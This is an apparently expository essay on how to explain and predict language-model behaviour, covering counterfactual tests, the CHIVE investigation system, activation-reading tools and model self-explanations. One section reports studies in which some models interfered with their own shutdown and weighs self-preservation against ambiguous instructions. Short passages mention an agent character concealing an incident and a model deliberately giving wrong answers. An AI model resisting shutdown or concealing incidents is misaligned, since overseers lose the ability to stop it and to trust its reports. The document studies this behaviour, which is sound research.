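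In a third case, the user claimed that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help them build a weapon, and asked for only the letter of the answer. The model Gemma often gave a wrong answer, followed by a statement that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who wanted to fool the user would not have added this statement. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was combining a refusal with the instruction to answer with a letter.

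A goal that belongs to a character can still explain part of what a model writes. The agent's wish to hide the incident explains why the reply calls the documents secure, just as Hamlet's wish for revenge explains some of what happens in the play. But only the prompt explains why the model wrote about such an agent, and we should not expect the wish to persist if the prompt changes. A character's goals can also harm real people if the model playing the character can send emails or run programs.

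Smith and colleagues expect actions to be better evidence of an AI system's beliefs than words. When people say one thing and do another, we usually judge their beliefs by what they do. If a model that only converses contradicts itself, it is hard to tell which statement reflects its belief, because there are no actions to compare its statements with. An agent that uses tools can act in ways that conflict with what it says.

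### Resisting shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with their own shutdown partway through a series of maths problems. Perhaps they were trying to preserve themselves. Or perhaps the instructions were ambiguous, since the models had to solve the problems and also allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested these explanations by rewording the instructions in a similar experiment. A message told the model that asking for its next problem would shut it down, and the researchers counted it as complying only if it asked immediately. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each version:

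| Instructions | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

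The rise from 7 to 84 per cent supports the ambiguity explanation, because it came from telling the model what to do about a shutdown. It isn't strong evidence against self-preservation, since a model could have a goal of staying on and still obey a direct instruction. The rise to 100 per cent also supports ambiguity, but the researchers changed two things at once. They said which instruction took priority, and they told the model to keep asking for problems, because it had sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing. Some of the earlier failures were therefore misunderstandings about how to comply.

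The threat to wipe the model made no difference, which counts against a strong drive to survive. It is weaker evidence against a slight one, because the instructions were already clear enough to produce full compliance. Adding the threat to the version with 84 per cent compliance would be a more sensitive test. If compliance fell, that would support the self-preservation explanation.

The last version is the best evidence that the models did not value survival for its own sake. A model that did would still have had a reason to resist after finishing the problems. Gemini didn't resist, which supports the view that it had been trying to complete its task.

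Palisade tried its own clearer instructions and found that some resistance remained. Google DeepMind also found that Palisade's wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's. These results support the claim that small differences in wording matter, but they do not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, as Google DeepMind acknowledge.

One commenter on Google DeepMind's post replied that clear instructions might outweigh a model's reason to avoid shutdown without removing that reason. A model trying to finish almost any task has a reason to stay switched on, and the commenter expected this reason to influence models more as they get better at long tasks. Another commenter answered that resisting shutdown to finish one assigned task is different from seeking to survive in general, and is less worrying if users can prevent it by stating their priorities.

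The first commenter is right that "ambiguous instructions" doesn't replace an explanation in terms of goals. One such explanation is that Gemini resisted because it wanted to finish the problems and couldn't if it was switched off. This fits all five results better than a wish to survive for its own sake. The ambiguity explains why Gemini put finishing the problems ahead of the shutdown in some versions and not in others.

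## Predicting behaviour on changed inputs as a test of explanations

Google DeepMind tested explanations of Gemini's resistance to shutdown by changing the model's instructions and checking what it did. Researchers can use this method to score an explanation. They give the explanation to someone, change the model's input, and ask the person to predict what the model will do. The explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how much it helps the person predict correctly.

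This score combines the two accounts of explanation. An explanation scores well if it is short and supports many correct predictions, as on the pattern-based account. But the predictions are about what happens when someone changes the input, as interventionists require, so an explanation that cites something that merely accompanies the behaviour should score badly.

### Pork in Casablanca

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied the idea to language models' explanations of their own answers. GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. The explanation was sensible, but it gave the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer the related question.

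Chen and colleagues measured the precision and generality of explanations. Precision is the share of changed questions on which the model gives the answer its explanation implies, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions an explanation covers, so an explanation that covers more varied questions scores higher. On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80 per cent. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to give explanations that people like may not make the explanations more precise.

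A reader whose predictions have a precision of 80 per cent might have done just as well without the explanation, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares predictions made with and without it. Randomness in a model's replies also limits how well anyone can predict them. If a model answers "yes" in 80 per cent of runs, nobody can reliably predict more than 80 per cent of its answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) estimates this limit with a hypothetical predictor that always guesses the model's most common answer.

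### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

Most tests of this kind plant a hint in the prompt, so the researchers know the likely cause in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted to study behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
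2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new replies each time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

Each investigation produces an explanation and up to four claims that an edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard the rest. With 30 replies before an edit and 30 after, chance alone can move the measured change by up to about 25 points, so the gap between 15 and 50 prevents most wrong labels. They also remove edits that changed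 several things at once. They don't treat the agent's explanations as correct answers, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded part is between 0 and 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 runs. When the agent renamed max and min to a and b, Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 runs. The names don't affect what the function computes, so Gemma's answers evidently didn't depend on the arithmetic alone.

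Further edits helped to narrow down the cause:

| Version of the prompt | Replies with the mistake |
|---|---|
| Original, with max and min | 87% |
| Names changed to a and b | 3% |
| Names changed to a and min | 17% |
| Names changed to max and offset | 7% |
| Names changed to multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Names changed to upper and lower | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
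| Comment added to explain what max and min do | 73% |
| Request added to look for bugs | 43% |

The mistake depends mostly on two names that together suggest the limits of a range. Changing either name nearly eliminates the mistake, and the rest of the script hardly matters. The agent also rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to be helpful. That seems too quick, since asking Gemma to look for bugs halved the rate of mistakes. CHIVE's prediction tests would leave out this 44-point change because it is too small for a claim to count as true and too large for it to count as false.

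### Three tools for reading activations

Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether common interpretability tools help someone predict the effects of edits. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim about an edit, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.
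- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in English.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few components, each with a short label.

The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a random true claim about Gemma above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
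|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The tools still affected predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect, which made it less accurate on true claims and more accurate on false ones.

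The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit causal statement in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for only three of 479 true claims (0.6 per cent).

One example shows how this can mislead a predictor. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. Changing that default stopped Gemma from choosing xqc. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned famous streamers. Opus leaned towards the right answer before seeing these descriptions, and afterwards concluded that the default didn't matter.

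Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a reason why causal statements are so rare. Training rewards one network for describing an activation well enough for a second network to rebuild it. A description can succeed by identifying the activation, even if it leaves out what the activation does. For example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first suggests how a model gets from a question about Dallas to the answer "Austin". If both descriptions let the second network rebuild the activation equally well, training does not favour the first.

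Sparse autoencoders also learn by reconstructing activations, so the argument applies to them too. It doesn't apply to activation oracles, which learn by answering questions. Another possible explanation is that activations, like any record of a single run, don't show what a different prompt would have done. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding causal relationships may require access to the weights, though they think better tools might find these relationships in the activations.

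### What the null result shows

Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that can change the prompt or the activations. A predictor with such a tool could run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting its result. The rule is fair for a test of prediction, but it excludes the methods that interventionists would expect to work best. The result shows that these three tools add little to a careful reading of the conversation when an edit to the prompt can reveal the cause. It is therefore not evidence against interchange interventions, or against explaining behaviour by activations in general.

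Similar tools have helped auditors discover behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into models. In those cases the activations often contain a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, such as a secret word, so the tools give auditors new information. In CHIVE's cases the cause is usually in the prompt, which the predictor already has. Some of the remaining errors may also be unavoidable, since nobody knows how accurate even a perfect predictor could be without running the edits.

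The result still matters for questions that editing a prompt can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. People rely on these tools most for such questions, because there is little other evidence to check. If a tool doesn't help on questions whose answers we can check, it deserves less trust on these, unless separate evidence shows that it works there.

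Šekrst and Geld suggest testing the tools' descriptions by intervention. Researchers would edit the part of a description about what an activation does, rebuild the activation from the new text, and use the difference to alter the model's activations. The developers of natural-language autoencoders did something like this while Claude was writing a rhyming couplet. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, Claude ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Such a test would make the descriptions more useful as explanations, but CHIVE's rules would exclude it.

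### Learning to predict and learning to explain

CHIVE's results can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to answer yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both became about as accurate on new investigations as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. They also improved on a kind of test that was not in their training, in which they had to predict whether removing a hint from the prompt would change the answer.

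Other copies of the models learned to write explanations from the same investigations, with much less consistent results. The difference is clearest when the hint was the user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a moral conflict. A model asked to predict should say that removing the opinion would change its verdict only if it really would, and a model asked to explain should cite the opinion only in the same cases. The table shows how often each did so:

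| Model and task | When the opinion mattered | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training to predict | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training to explain | 84% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8, predicting Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% |
| Opus 4.8, explaining Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |

Both models usually predicted correctly whether the opinion had mattered, but when asked to explain, they cited it as a cause almost regardless of whether it had. The larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, did not show the same contrast. After training to predict, it still rarely answered that removing the opinion would matter. It was right in about 56 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent after training to explain.

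Karvonen and colleagues also gave the trained models' explanations to other models, which used them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Harry Mayne and colleagues had reported a more positive result for models that explained how they classified data in tables. That task may be easier than explaining unusual behaviour in long conversations.

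A model might predict its own behaviour well because it has access to information about itself that outsiders lack. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict Qwen3-8B's behaviour, using the same data that Qwen3-8B was trained on to predict itself, and vice versa. Each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. This suggests the models had learned how the target tends to behave, which an outsider could learn too. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that such privileged access is possible for certain tasks but not reliable.

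### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found evidence of a closer connection between a model's behaviour and its reports of that behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a hint or other cue were removed from the prompt. The training answers described the model as it was before training. A penalty kept the model's behaviour close to the original, but some of the model's answers still changed.

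When the old and new behaviour called for different reports, the trained model usually described its new behaviour. It did so 79 per cent of the time for multiple-choice questions with a hint, 82 per cent for moral conflicts, and 63 per cent for requests that it might refuse. This is surprising because the training rewarded only descriptions of the old behaviour. Guo and colleagues call the effect introspective coupling. It disappeared when they removed the penalty and the model's behaviour drifted further.

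They also copied activations between prompts at many places in the network and measured the effects on the answer and the report. Places that affected one tended to affect the other, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model without the penalty. This suggests that the model uses some of the same processing to give an answer and to report on it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes such overlap as a criterion for introspection.

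The reports in Guo and colleagues' study cover only whether and how an answer would change, so they are closer to CHIVE's yes-or-no predictions than to open-ended explanations. Each model also learned about only one kind of cue. This may be why Guo and colleagues found signs of self-knowledge that Karvonen and colleagues did not. When its behaviour is more varied, a model may have to learn its general habits before any inside information helps.

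### What would count against a claim about self-explanation

A correlation between answers and explanations can have several causes. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks what evidence would show that a model's explanation uses whatever caused its answer. The experiments used multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but at most 6.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned the expert. The models might still have used the sentence internally when writing their explanations.

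Eftekharizadeh compared three common kinds of evidence with controls that should fail if the explanation really depends on the expert's choice:

| Evidence | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few parts of the network carry most of the sentence's effect on the explanation | Similar parts, chosen at random | The advantage was too small to meet the standard set in advance |
| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation | Activations from a prompt in which the expert chose another option | Nearly the same effect, 0.189 compared with 0.194 |
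| Removing the activation pattern that encodes the expert's choice changes the explanation | A pattern fitted after scrambling the record of which option the expert chose | In the model with the largest effect, the control produced 61 to 76 per cent of it |

In the last test, the researcher could recover the expert's choice from the activations almost perfectly, but this did not show that the explanation used that choice. A more common control, a random pattern with similar statistics, would have missed the problem. A fourth model passed one version of this test, but the intervention changed its activations about three to twelve times as much as the controls did, which could account for the result.

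Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these experiments did not show that the explanations use the expert's sentence, since the explanations might use it in a way the tests missed. The controls are also relevant to Guo and colleagues' correlation, because some places in a network affect almost everything that follows. Changing them could alter both an answer and a report even if the two have no special connection. The correlation of 0.53 in the model without coupling suggests that this happens to some extent. Copying activations that differ in everything except the relevant behaviour would help to measure how much.

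### Good predictions without an explanation

An exact copy of a model is already a counterexample to the symmetry thesis, because it predicts the model's behaviour without explaining it. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models can also predict another model's behaviour well without an explanation of it. They asked models to predict how a classifier would label texts, and chose the texts so that the classifier labelled half of them correctly. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50 per cent. Without explanations or examples of the classifier's labels, some predictors scored above 70 per cent, so they must have predicted at least 40 per cent of its mistakes. Adding explanations made little difference.

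Researchers sometimes hide the names of the labels so that predictors have to rely on the explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. An "explanation" that merely linked, for example, "Class 0" with the word "surgeon" scored better than every real method they tried, although it contained nothing about how the classifier reaches its decisions.

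### True explanations that don't help

A true explanation can also score badly. A model's weights determine its outputs, but, as Chen and colleagues point out, hardly anyone could use them to predict an answer. The score also depends on who reads the explanation, because a true explanation may add nothing for a reader who has already guessed it.

A reader can also draw the wrong conclusion from a true explanation. Suppose a model explains an answer with the rule that omnivores can use chopsticks, and a reader infers that it will answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can. If the model wrongly classifies pigs as herbivores, it may answer "no" while still following its rule. Chen and colleagues' method would count this against the explanation, because they instruct readers to fill gaps with their own knowledge.

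Other explanations are about changes that the test doesn't include, such as changes to training data. An early version of Claude sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts because its training data contained translated prompts with untranslated replies. This explanation accounts for the behaviour well and shows how to prevent it, but it may not help anyone predict which words in a prompt would stop the Russian replies.

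Even for a single output, tests that change the input in different ways can disagree about an explanation. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", the label may stay "positive" when only "superb" is kept, and also when only "superb" is deleted. The first result would support "superb" as an explanation, but the second would not. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that researchers have to justify their choice of score by what the explanation is for, such as telling a loan applicant the main reasons for a refusal.

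### Separating explanatory knowledge from predictive skill

Tests are most useful when an explanation and a successful rule of thumb predict different results. Suppose a predictor has learned only that renaming variables usually corrects Gemma's mistakes. It would correctly predict that "multiplier" and "offset" work, but it would also predict that "upper" and "lower" do. Someone who knows that Gemma is misled by names suggesting the limits of a range would expect the mistake to persist with "upper" and "lower". The mistake persisted in 57 per cent of replies with those names, compared with 10 per cent with "multiplier" and "offset".

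To test whether a model has explanatory knowledge, researchers could ask it to write down its explanation before they choose such edits, then give the explanation to readers who could not predict the results without it. If it improved the readers' predictions, and an equally detailed explanation that cited the wrong cause did not, the model would have passed on knowledge of what the behaviour depends on. A model that can only answer "yes" or "no" about each edit could not pass this test, however accurate its answers were.

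The test would not show whether the model found the explanation by introspection or by studying its own behaviour as an outsider would. To find out, researchers would also have to change the internal cause of the answer and see whether the explanation changed with it, using controls like Eftekharizadeh's. So far, the evidence that models have explanatory knowledge of their own behaviour is weaker than the evidence that they can predict the effects of edits.
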